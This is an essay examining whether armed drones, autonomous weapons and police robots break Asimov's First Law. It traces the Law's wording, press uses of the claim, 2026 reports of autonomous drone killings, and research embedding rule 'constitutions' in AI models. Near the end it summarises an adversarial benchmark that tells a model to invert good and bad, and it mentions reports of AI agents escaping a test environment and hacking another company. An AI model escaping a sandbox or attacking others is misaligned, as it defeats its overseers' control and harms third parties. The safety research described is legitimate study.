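# Do armed drones and military robots violate Asimov's First Law?

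## What does Asimov's First Law say, and would an armed drone break it?

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented the Three Laws of Robotics for the robots in his stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Since at least 2005, journalists and commentators have applied it to real machines, and some have written that armed drones and military robots break it. Whether they are right depends partly on the wording of the Law, which has a second half and repeatedly causes problems in Asimov's own stories, and partly on what a given weapon does between launch and explosion.

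Asimov first stated all three Laws together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the collection *I, Robot* (1950) he presents them as an extract from an invented manual, the "Handbook of Robotics, 56th Edition, 2058 A.D." In order of priority they run:

1. The First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being," it begins, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm."
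2. The Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. The Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

Under Asimov's ranking of the laws, neither a soldier's order to fire nor self-defence excuses a robot for harming a human, because obedience ranks second and self-preservation third. In the story "Evidence", Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin compares the First Law with ordinary human decency and remarks that people refrain from harming one another except in extremes such as war, or to save a greater number. The Law as written has neither exception. Its second half, the inaction clause, also forbids a robot to stand by while a human comes to harm. Asimov traced that clause to Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which forbids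 killing but says there is no need to try too hard to keep anyone alive.

Asimov credited the Laws to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, and dated their conversation to 23 December 1940. Campbell replied that Asimov already had the Laws in his head and only needed to state them. The science news service Inside Science gives a similar account, in which Campbell wrote down the rules that Asimov's robots were obeying. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in 1941, before the full set was published.

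Asimov wanted to get away from the Frankenstein plot that the robot stories of his youth kept repeating, in which, as he summarized it, "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Clarke (1993) quotes this phrase at the start of *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part study of the stories as an exercise in engineering design. In a 1980 essay, Asimov wrote that a robot ought to meet safety standards like any other machine.

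### Rules in the wiring

Asimov's engineers build the Laws into the robot's fictional "positronic" brain, so the robot physically can't act against the First Law the way a person can break a legal one. Clarke cites a line from the stories to the effect that the idea should never even enter the robot's mind. Some robots that discover they have broken the Law by accident suffer a mental collapse that permanently ruins the brain. Within the fiction, then, a violation of the First Law is something close to a hardware failure.

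Asimov needed the Laws to go wrong to make interesting stories, and he said with some relief that their 61 words were ambiguous enough to keep him supplied. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law, which makes the robot obey, has only a weak effect. The builders have also given this expensive model a strengthened Third Law, which makes it protect itself. Because the pool is dangerous, the robot circles it at the distance where the two Laws balance. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which triggers the First Law's inaction clause and overrides the other two Laws. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear.

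"Little Lost Robot" shows how removing part of the Law can create a loophole. People at a research base work for short periods in mild radiation, and the robots keep destroying their own brains by rushing in to rescue them. The base therefore gets robots without the inaction clause. Calvin realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then not catch it. Letting go would not break the shortened Law because the robot could still prevent the injury, and failing to catch the weight would be inaction, which the Law no longer forbids.

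### Law-abiding robots that kill

Asimov also showed how robots could be used to kill someone without breaking the First Law, most thoroughly in *The Naked Sun*, a murder mystery set on Solaria, a planet with few humans and millions of robots. His detective, Elijah Baley, points out that everybody misquotes the Law. The accurate version is that a robot "may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being", and the same condition applies to inaction. A robot can therefore put poison in a glass if it doesn't know that the powder is poison. A careful murderer can also split the job among several robots, so that none knows enough of the plan to recognise it as murder.

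Baley then applies the idea to war. He imagines a spacecraft with a positronic brain and no crew, whose brain assumes that every other ship is also a robot. It could fight faster and carry heavier weapons than a crewed ship, and it would kill human crews without breaking the First Law because it would not know they existed.

The other way around the Law is to narrow the definition of "human". Solaria's robot builders program some robots to count only people with a Solarian accent as human, and these robots will attack any other visitor. In another Asimov novel, a master persuades his robot that a short man can't be human because everyone on the robot's home world is tall, and the robot nearly kills the man. Clarke quotes a later character's conclusion that even the First Law might not be absolute if human beings are "whatever those who design robots define them to be".

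Asimov's later stories offer another, weaker loophole. In the original scheme, a robot may not judge who deserves to die, and may not harm a person, in one story's phrase, of the "variety skunk or variety angel". But his later robots do weigh numbers, and some accept harm to one person in order to save several. He later added a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole above any individual. The first robot to act on it destroys its own brain in doing so, because it can't be sure that it has calculated correctly. These stories give a defender of armed robots only limited support, because the robot has to make the judgement itself, and an officer's assurance that the strike will save lives isn't enough.

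### Three kinds of armed machine

Real weapons differ in how much a person still does after launch. With a remotely operated weapon, a person steers and fires from a distance. The Reaper, a missile-carrying aircraft with no one aboard, works this way when its crew flies it from the ground and fires on what they see on a camera screen. So does SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a gun.

Other weapons home in or fire automatically. A person picks the target for a guided missile, and the missile steers itself there. Armies in Ukraine now do the same with cheap drones. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and image-recognition software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch of the flight. According to *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war until the summer of 2026.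 The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since the 1970s, needs even less human input. Once it is running, it finds and shoots at incoming missiles, aircraft and boats that match criteria its crew has set, because no sailor could react in time.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition, and a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar description in September 2026. The Phalanx also fits this definition, and many lists of autonomous weapons include it. Some definitions are broad enough to include land mines. For the First Law, what a machine searches for matters more than whether it fits the definition. A Phalanx searches for fast objects approaching its ship, while the drones in the 2026 reports searched for things to destroy in places where people were present.

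### The killings reported in 2026

In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested such drones about two years earlier. According to the summary of the report in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets by itself. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described the test.

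That is nearly all the evidence. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, reported the killings as fact in the headline, while the German broadcaster ntv, in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), attributed them to a weapons maker who "claims" them. The German wording is better. The accounts disagree over whether two soldiers or several died, and since the drones transmitted nothing, somebody must have counted the dead by other means. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, but still included the words "if confirmed". The claim that these were the first such killings is even less certain, because a UN panel reported in 2021 that a Kargu-2 drone had hunted down people in Libya in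 2020.

In the second case, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, leaving wreckage and killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the same day that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

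Meduza lists the investigators' reasons for thinking that no one was steering. The drones of this type that they examined had a camera but no antenna. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, so Ukrainian experts could read its contents. They found terrain pictures for keeping to the route and code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. They concluded that an operator programs in a place, such as a petrol station, and that on arrival the drone uses its camera to select a final target there, such as a propane tank.

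Yildirim (2026) recounts in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, with people sheltering nearby. All the forensic findings come from one side in the war. Times reporters saw and photographed two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in their article. Even so, a missing antenna and a readable list of targets are much stronger evidence than one manufacturer's recollection.

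### One truck, three weapons

Suppose an army wants to destroy a supply truck parked behind a front line with its driver asleep in the cab.

The crew of a Reaper drone sees a truck on a screen, knows there is a man inside, and decides to fire. The aircraft only relays images to the crew and carries out their command. It doesn't recognise people or understand harm, so if it is a tool, it breaks the First Law about as much as a rifle does. If it is a robot, it breaks the Law by obeying the command to fire. Clarke reads the First Law as barring a robot from being used as an instrument in a killing, and from continuing a programmed task once the task would injure someone, so a Reaper with the brain of an Asimov robot would refuse to launch the missile.

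A Reaper that obeyed the First Law would have to refuse to attack and, under the inaction clause, also try to keep the driver from harm, including from the next aircraft that comes. If the truck is full of shells that will kill people tomorrow, the clause is also a reason not to leave the truck alone. The Reaper would presumably wait until the driver woke up and walked off, and then destroy the shells. It would have to protect the enemy in the same way by destroying its own side's ammunition, so no air force would buy one.

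With a drone that has automatic lock-on, the pilot still chooses the truck, but software takes over for the last few hundred metres. The software tracks the patch of the image that continues to look like the one the pilot marked. The driver isn't part of the calculation, whether he is asleep or awake, and the drone would hold its course even if he jumped out and waved. The decision and the knowledge both stay with the pilot, as they did with the Reaper crew. The only difference is that the pilot may no longer be able to call off the strike after a change of mind.

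The Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, is automatic like the lock-on drone, but it fires at incoming threats rather than parked trucks. When it shoots down a missile, it injures no one and protects the ship's crew, as the inaction clause would require. In that role, it is the closest thing any navy has to an Asimov robot. But its criteria for a threat don't include whether anyone is aboard, so it can also fire on an aircraft with a pilot. Baley's warship makes the same mistake, but it does so because it wrongly believes its targets have no crew, while the Phalanx has no beliefs about crews.

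It is harder to say who decides when the drone is autonomous. An officer has chosen an area and a kind of target, here trucks, and software has chosen this truck. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes of Zaporizhzhia that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Nobody picked our driver at any stage either. Unlike the Reaper, the drone has an alternative, since nobody is holding the controls and it could veer off into a field. But its software recognises trucks without connecting them to people who might be hurt, just as Baley's warship has no notion of a crew.

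If the officer had told the drone to look for soldiers, the answer would change. Software of this sort typically draws a box around a shape in the picture, scores how well the shape fits a label, and steers the drone at the box. If the label is "person", the drone does in a thin sense recognise a human being, and it attacks because of that recognition, which is the opposite of what the First Law requires. The Bakhmut drones may have worked like this, since they reportedly hit soldiers as well as a vehicle, but the published accounts don't give the labels. Such a drone probably doesn't know that harm will follow in any sense that Baley would accept, because it has a score and a heading but no representation of injury. A designer could also try to avoid the problem as the Solarians did, by naming the label "hostile" instead of "person", but the drone would still attack the same people.

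The result depends on which of Asimov's two wordings one applies. Under the 1942 text, any robot that blows up the truck has injured a human being, whether or not it knew people were inside, so a weapon avoids breaking the law only if it isn't a robot. That is easy to argue for the Reaper and the missile but hard for the autonomous drone. Baley's wording forbids only harm the robot knows it will cause. Nearly all of these weapons comply with it, including the Zaporizhzhia drone, and only a machine that searches for people comes close to breaking it. This result is uncomfortable because it clears a weapon on the ground that its makers kept it from knowing what it would do. Asimov plainly meant it to be uncomfortable, since his detective brings up the warship as a warning.

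### Asimov on tools

In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest commentary in the November issue of the home-computing magazine Compute!, Asimov declined praise for inventing the Laws. He wrote that they were obvious and apply "as a matter of course, to every tool that human beings use". He explained that a tool must be safe to use, must do its job provided that it does so safely, and must stay in one piece unless its use or somebody's safety requires its destruction.

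An armed drone does well on this test. It must not explode while the launch crew is handling it, it must fly where they send it, and a drone that explodes on its target falls under the exception for tools whose use destroys them. But these rules protect the user. A sword with a good hilt also passes, regardless of whom it injures. If "safe" means safe for everyone, then swords, rifles and bombs failed the First Law long before drones existed, and the Law does not automatically apply to every tool. If it means safe for the user, the Law does not protect the driver in the truck. Neither reading gives a reason to single out robots.

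In the essay's better-known passage, Asimov says people often asked him whether his Laws would really govern robots flexible enough to choose among different courses of behaviour. He answered yes, because he thought the Laws were the only way rational people could deal with robots, or with anything else. Reapers and guided missiles don't have that flexibility. The drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia meet the condition only in part, since they picked among targets, but no account describes one that could hold back to spare a person in the way. Asimov was not predicting that weapons makers would comply. He added that whenever he gave this answer, he remembered sadly that human beings are not always rational.

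## Where has the claim appeared, and what did its authors mean?

A writer who says that an armed robot breaks the First Law may mean literally that the law applies to the robot and the robot has broken it. More often, the writer is only contrasting Asimov's robots, which can't knowingly hurt people, with real robots that engineers build to do so. The claim can also be a moral one, that robots ought to be bound by something like the First Law, whether or not they are now. The headline phrase "breaks Asimov's First Law" fits all three readings, but the text below it usually shows which one the author meant.

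The comparison predates the armed drones that made it popular. In 1994 the journalist Gareth Branwyn wrote in Wired about the prospect of armed "robot cops" and called the First Law "clearly open for review in light of current events". Elon University has the passage in a collection of predictions. Branwyn was drawing a wry contrast, and his remark seems to have received little attention at the time.

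### A bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun

The claim became popular with SWORDS, an armed robot that the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller made by bolting a remote-controlled gun mount onto Talon, its bomb-disposal robot. In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that the US Army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq in March or April. Slashdot, a technology site where readers discuss news, covered the plan in *Pentagon To Send Robot Soldiers to Iraq* (2005). Some readers had evidently already thought of Asimov, because the post includes a warning that the "Rules of Robotics" they were linking to "don't really apply to remote-controlled drones". One reader replied that the rules "don't apply in real life" either. Both of the main objections to the claim had thus been published by 22 January 2005, about as early as the claim itself.

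An article from around the same time, apparently from Technovelgy, a website that matches news stories to ideas from science fiction, put the claim in the form that lasted. Its author described SWORDS as about to become the first working robots actually designed to break the First Law. The author also explained that the machines were not autonomous, and that a soldier drove them with two joysticks and a video screen. In February somebody posted a New York Times story about the Pentagon's robot plans on a web forum under the title *So Much For The "First Law of Robotics"*, which expresses the contrast reading.

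The Democracy Center's *Isaac Asimov, Where are You When We Need You?* belongs with the moral reading. It seems to date from the same months, since the author is still waiting for the next Star Wars film to show whether Jedi Knights can beat a clone army. The author worries that the United States will go to war more easily once war is "cheap, both in terms of life and money". The title invokes Asimov as someone who might have talked the army out of it.

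The story came back on 15 March 2006, when Nick Farrell of the British technology site The Inquirer published "Robots break Asimov's first law". The text, reprinted in CounterVortex's *Killer robots fight in Iraq*, is milder than the headline. Farrell wrote that the army was deploying robots "capable of breaking" the Law, and explained that a human operator checks the target and orders the gun to fire. Slashdot linked to the story as *U.S. Army Robots Break Asimov's First Law* and drew 821 comments. The next day, Defense Review used the headline "New Military Robots Violate Isaac Asimov's First Law", according to SourceWatch's *TALON SWORDS*.

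Very little of this was new. Slashdot soon added an update admitting that the story went back to a 2005 article, with the excuse, "But com'on, robots with machine guns!" Farrell's piece has the same rates of fire as the 2005 article, and the same remark that the military had used the underlying robot for "at least four years", although another year had passed. The main change was that headlines in 2006 described the robot as breaking the Law, whereas in 2005 it had been described as designed to break it.

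### What SWORDS actually did

No SWORDS robots were in Iraq in March 2006. According to Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine that later investigated the programme, the army declared the robot ready in December 2004 but abruptly cancelled a press demonstration planned for 1 March 2005, citing "logistics issues", and put the robot through a safety review in 2006. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, dates the arrival of the first three armed units to June 2007. Strange Horizons gives early 2008, which must be wrong because two reports from 2007 already place the robots in Iraq. One of them, StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007), names the unit that received them, the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, and says the army officially intended them as armed sentries.

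Sharkey concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the army never used the robots in action once they were there, and Strange Horizons reports that it never let them fire a shot. Earlier versions had sometimes taken up to eight seconds to act on a command. Engineers changed the robots so that they would ignore any order that didn't arrive at once, and added a switch to shut them down. The programme manager, Michael Zecca, said in an interview reposted as *Robot Soldiers* (2007), "So now we can kill the unit if it goes crazy." He also said that he had more robots ready but no money to send them.

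In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground systems, told a robotics conference that the robot's gun had once started moving when nobody intended it to. Bloggers turned this into a story about robots aiming at American troops. Foster-Miller called that an "urban legend" and insisted that the three robots were still in Iraq, though it admitted to three small movement faults during earlier tests in the United States. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* then passed on a correction from Popular Mechanics, which had broken the original story, saying that the withdrawal was itself a rumour. It is still unclear why the funding stopped. Foster-Miller moved on to a larger successor, MAARS, and shipped the first one to Iraq that June.

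SWORDS, the robot in the most famous version of the claim, probably never hurt anybody, but other machines had. In 2002 the CIA killed people in Yemen with a missile from a Predator, a remotely flown aircraft. According to Sharkey, the first ground robot to hurt anyone was the MARCbot, a cheap device resembling a toy truck with a camera on a stalk, which soldiers used for looking under cars. One American unit in Iraq strapped anti-personnel mines to its MARCbots, sent them down alleys to look for ambushers, and blew up the ones they found. If a remote-controlled machine counts as a robot, this was a far better example than SWORDS, but the soldiers had improvised it, and no manufacturer was advertising it.

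### What the readers objected to

Many Slashdot readers in 2006 pointed out that the Laws are fiction. One compared the headline to accusing computers of breaking a commandment from the novel *Dune*. This objection defeats the literal reading but has no bearing on the other two, because a person can complain that the world has turned out worse than a story without thinking the story was law.

Others argued that SWORDS wasn't a robot in Asimov's sense, since "it's ultimately a human that makes the decision to fire". A former soldier concluded that the operator would be responsible for whatever the machine did, because it was only an extension of him. This objection answers the claim about SWORDS, but anyone who relies on it alone has more or less agreed that a gun that chose its own targets would break the Law.

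Several readers suggested instead that earlier weapons had already broken the law. If SWORDS counts, one asked, "wasn't Asimov's first law broken decades ago, perhaps even by the V1", the German flying bomb of the Second World War? Another, who had served in the navy, proposed the Phalanx ship's gun, which, unlike SWORDS, picks its own targets. As these readers had noticed, the headline needs a definition of "robot" that includes a radio-controlled machine but excludes every earlier guided weapon, and it's hard to think of one that isn't based only on appearance.

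Another group thought the Law would be useless even if somebody adopted it. A machine would have to work out what counts as harm, what counts as a person and where the people are, and one commenter thought all of this was impossible to compute with certainty. Others were baffled that anyone admired rules whose author had written a book about their failures. But one reader defended speculative fiction as the place where people often first address the consequences of a new technology.

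An artist later tried to answer these objections by building a robot that would actually break the First Law. The description of *The First Law* excludes drones because a person makes the decision, and excludes land mines and radar-operated guns because they are "a glorified tripwire" and make no decision. The artist's robot decides whether to injure each person it detects, and the artist can't predict the result. This is the most careful of the literal claims, but nobody gave the robot the First Law to follow.

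### "Engineered to violate"

The comparison became common after SWORDS. In April 2008 Next Nature (2008), a website about technology and nature, introduced MAARS by declaring Asimov's laws "down the drain". MAARS had a fail-safe to stop it firing at its own control unit, so the writer jokingly revised the First Law, crossing out "humans" and writing in "control unit", purely to contrast MAARS with Asimov's laws. A year later the strategist Peter Singer (2009) complained in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that people "always seem to bring up" the Three Laws when they talk about robots and ethics.

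The geographer Ian Shaw made a stronger claim in *The Future of Killer Robots* (2012). He wrote that Asimov's fiction was becoming fact, but that "instead of adhering to the Three Laws", the real machines were "being engineered to violate them". Taken literally, this would mean that engineers knew the Laws and deliberately designed machines to break them, but Shaw names no such engineers. His own account also weakens the literal reading, because the machines he describes still depended on people. Keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, and the Human Rights Watch report he was discussing, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, acknowledged that they did not yet exist.

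Shaw prefers to define autonomy as "the capacity to influence other things in the world", and on that definition drones are already autonomous. But so are volcanoes, mosquitoes and insulin, which are his own examples, so something can be autonomous in his sense without being expected to obey the First Law. His words "instead of adhering" show that he is comparing imaginary robots with real ones. He doesn't ask anyone to adopt the Laws, and he ends by doubting that drones can be unmade.

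In Truthout's *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics*, a 2014 satire, the anti-war writer David Swanson complains that the Pentagon has hired philosophy professors to work out how robots can kill people ethically, when he would have recited Asimov's Laws for $20 million. "A robot designed to kill human beings is designed to violate the first law," he writes. This resembles the literal reading, but Swanson also argues that the project violates the Second Law even more fundamentally. In his view, the Pentagon wants robots because they would obey orders to harm people when "a moral being would disobey".

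Swanson then drafts replacement laws, beginning with "A Pentagon robot must kill and injure human beings as ordered." He finds them hardly different from the rules that human soldiers already follow, and he thinks the difference people see between piloted and autonomous drones disappears once they know more about the pilots. The piece is a clear case of the moral reading, and it also shows how broad that reading can be. Swanson objects to killing on orders, so replacing every armed robot with an infantryman wouldn't satisfy him. His article uses the First Law as a short statement of pacifism.

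Most journalists make weaker claims about the First Law. Alphr's *Will killer robots make us safer?* opens with the law, then moves to August 2017, when more than 100 AI experts, led by Elon Musk, signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. The article never claims that anyone has broken the law, and uses it only to introduce the arguments about such weapons, including one from a computer scientist who thinks they could reduce casualties. The title of The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* oddly treats the Laws as outdated regulations that could be revised for military use.

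### The Dallas robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. After hours of failed negotiation, the police attached explosives to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, sent it to where he was hiding in a parking garage, and detonated them, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, said they "saw no other option". Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never before killed anyone with a robot.

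In this case, unlike with SWORDS, someone had been killed. The blog post *Asimov's First Law of Robotics Broken* (2016) appeared two days later, and a robotics forum had a thread called *Asimov's First Law Broken by a Police Robot*. Both titles make the claim in its most literal form, though the blogger had borrowed the idea from a friend and admitted to "still processing this". An anonymous reader replied that the machine was "a remote control bomb" and that a human was responsible for its every move. A column in The Washington Times (2016) made the same point, that "a man actually pulled the trigger", without mentioning Asimov.

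The anonymous reader was right, and the Dallas robot is if anything a weaker candidate than SWORDS, since it only carried the explosive charge to where people wanted it. Other writers were vaguer. Fortune (2016) reported that people were invoking "the dystopian worlds of Isaac Asimov and Robocop", which is unfair to Asimov, who invented his robots to get away from that kind of story. Another blogger, in *First Law Of Robotics* (2016), quoted the Laws and credited Asimov with foreseeing some of the ethical questions, but didn't claim that any Law had been broken.

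After a grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018, the Texas lawyer Ray Ramirez discussed the case in a newspaper column, The Observer's *Killer robot report* (2018). The decision reminded him of Asimov's Zeroth Law, which arguably lets a robot harm one person for the good of humanity. The law fits the case poorly, because a cornered gunman endangers the people near him and hardly humanity. But Ramirez mainly argued that the robot had taken the place of a trial, and that many people accepted this because humans had controlled the robot throughout. He wanted those who write the algorithms or send in the robots to "always be held accountable". This moral argument about armed robots does not depend on Asimov's laws.

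Colin Broadmoor's argument in *Breaking the First Law* (2020) relies on Asimov more than any other on the list. Broadmoor was responding to the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods, who had called the First Law an anachronism because the military was already arming robots. He replied that nobody calls the Hippocratic oath irrelevant because some doctors have committed atrocities. He also pointed out that Murphy held a professorship named after the arms maker Raytheon. The point about funding doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but the comparison with the oath is a good one, since people can break a rule constantly without making it a bad rule. The comparison fails in one respect, because doctors do swear oaths and no weapons engineer has ever sworn to uphold the First Law.

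Broadmoor writes in his conclusion that the First Law "has already been broken", but that we can work towards a world "in which it becomes a reality". He half concedes here that the law isn't real yet, and strictly, nobody can break a law that isn't real. The sentence makes sense as a moral appeal, meaning that we have acted in ways the rule would forbid and that we should adopt it. It is probably the clearest statement of the moral reading anywhere.

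### After the first autonomous killings

Established outlets appear to have published few examples in 2025 and 2026. The best recent one is an "Asimov Manifesto" by a professional futurist on the website Futurist Speaker. It is undated, but was written at least eighty years after "Runaround" and was prompted by a photograph of a robot dog with a rifle on its back. The author accuses weapons makers of dismantling the First Law "contract by contract, prototype by prototype" and wants governments to write the law into a binding treaty.

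The proposed treaty text ends at "A robot may not injure a human being", omitting the inaction clause. It also fits poorly with the manifesto's other principles. One of them forbids robots that move about in public or contested space to kill without "a verified, accountable, real-time human decision", which implies that they may kill with one. The author seems to want a person in charge of each killing, but has proposed a rule that would forbid the killing altogether.

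Commentators on the reports of autonomous drones killing people at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia mostly didn't claim that the drones violated Asimov's First Law. Binoy Kampmark (2026), in *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*, invoked Skynet, the computer system that makes war on humanity in the Terminator films. Rebecca Gordon (2026), in *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, compared the drones to AI agents that had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote about the coming treaty talks in Geneva. Perhaps writers had less use for a fictional law when they had real negotiations to report. The claim was most popular when soldiers operated the robots by joystick, and it became less common as autonomous machines, which fit it better, arrived.

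## Did the First Law ever bind a robot designer or a weapons programme?

Taken literally, the claim holds only if the First Law applied to somebody. Nobody has pointed to an army or a manufacturer that adopted it for its weapons. Critics of the claim usually also argue that nobody could or would have adopted it. Some of their arguments are stronger than others, and one is weaker now than when it was first made.

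Even in the stories, the First Law doesn't apply to engineers. A writer for the robotics site Robohub observes that "a human cannot break Asimov's laws", because Asimov addressed them only to robots. An engineer in his fiction who built a killing machine would have done something terrible without violating the First Law. To fill this gap, Clarke reasoned that Asimov's world must also make it illegal for people to manufacture a robot that the Laws don't govern, and he drafted a "Meta-Law" under which no such robot may act. A headline writer who accuses the Pentagon of breaking the First Law is relying on Clarke's addition.

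### A rule from a story

Singer's first objection to the Laws is that they "are fiction", a device for driving plots. Sawyer (1991), himself a science fiction writer, had said much the same in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*. He called the Laws "cute suggestions" and added that no existing computer or robot had even the rudiments of them built in.

If remote-controlled machines count as robots, some of the supposed violations are older than the Law. The Soviet army used radio-controlled tanks armed with flamethrowers and machine guns in the Winter War against Finland in 1939–40, with a crew steering each one from a second tank. Asimov didn't formulate the Laws until December 1940. In 1942, the year he published "Runaround", the German army began using the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosives that a soldier steered through a cable and then blew up.

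Asimov made up the First Law for his stories, but it could still become binding. A defence ministry could write it into a contract, for example, and the contractor would then have to follow it. Anyone who says the Law was broken therefore has to name somebody who adopted it.

People influenced by the Laws are much easier to find than designers who followed them. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, credited Asimov's fiction with his lifelong interest in robots and later asked Asimov for a foreword to his robotics manual. Clarke thought that the Laws affected the work of practising roboticists, "if only subconsciously". iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's book but still sold a military robot, the PackBot, to the army.

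### "How the heck do you program that?"

Rodney Brooks of iRobot told Singer that its robots didn't follow the Laws for a simple reason: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the Laws "are in English. How the heck do you program that?"

In 2009 this was a serious objection. As Slashdot readers had pointed out three years earlier, a machine would first have to recognise people and harm. It would then have to predict which of its own movements would lead to harm. The inaction clause is even harder to implement, because the robot would have to watch everyone within reach for any injury it could prevent. Clarke also couldn't find Asimov addressing whether the First Law keeps running after someone orders a robot guard to do nothing until it hears its name. If it doesn't, a burglar can disable the guard with that order.

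The part of the objection about English no longer holds. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote Wilson's question in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and reply that current AI models can take rules in ordinary language. They put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt. They then describe a situation and an instruction, often with a picture, and ask whether the instruction violates the rules. The situations come from altered photographs of homes and offices, injury reports from American hospitals, and invented dilemmas. They score the model by the share of its answers that agree with human judgements.

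Asimov's Three Laws were among the constitutions they tried. They also ran an adversarial version, in which they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but to keep following its constitution. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
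| Best machine-written constitution, 128 rules | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The Three Laws made little difference to a well-behaved model. On the injury questions alone, Gemini scored slightly worse with them (87.6%) than without rules (89.7%), while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly better. The laws helped much more when the model was hostile, but the comparison overstates their benefit because the researchers asked the model without rules a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

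The software amends a rule by finding a case in which it gives a bad result and adding an exception. Its example for the First Law is a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure a human being. The amendment lets the robot minimise harm instead. Surprisingly, the amended Laws scored lower than Asimov's originals, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves more room for interpretation by a hostile model.

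Both models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. A larger problem is that a robot could still commit a violation that its model recognises. Asimov's robots can't act against the Law. To get the same effect, Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each command before it reached the robot's body, but they didn't build the full system. They also warn that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

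An earlier Google DeepMind project, *AutoRT* (2024), used such rules on real robots. A language model generated tasks for robots that moved around looking for objects to handle, and a "Robot Constitution" limited which tasks it could suggest. Some rules were practical, such as not attempting jobs that need two arms. The foundational ones were reworded versions of Asimov's. This is probably the closest a real design team has come to giving its robots the First Law, though the team chose the rule itself and could rewrite it at any time.

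Researchers have also drawn rules from science fiction more widely, which seems to be a good source largely because its robots behave badly. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), the decisions made by fictional robots and AIs agreed with human preferences only 21.2% of the time. A language model judging the same situations agreed 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when given a constitution derived from the stories.

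A group at Princeton is trying to put the rules into separate hardware, which is closer to what Asimov imagined. In *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) say that roboticists generally accept the principle of doing no harm, but that there are "few if any efforts to implement the laws". Their design borrows from the equipment inspectors use to verify nuclear weapons. On one side of the box, a language model plans movements to help the user. It sends the plan through a one-way link to the other side, which only checks it against the rules and never receives the user's request.

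In their demonstration, a user tells a four-legged robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium, so the system can have the robot weigh it or hold a Geiger counter to it before deciding. If the plan is unsafe, or the system can't determine whether it is safe, it silently drops the command. These checks reduce some of the ignorance that Asimov's murderers exploited. But the box protects people only if the manufacturer installs it, and a company building an armed drone has no reason to.

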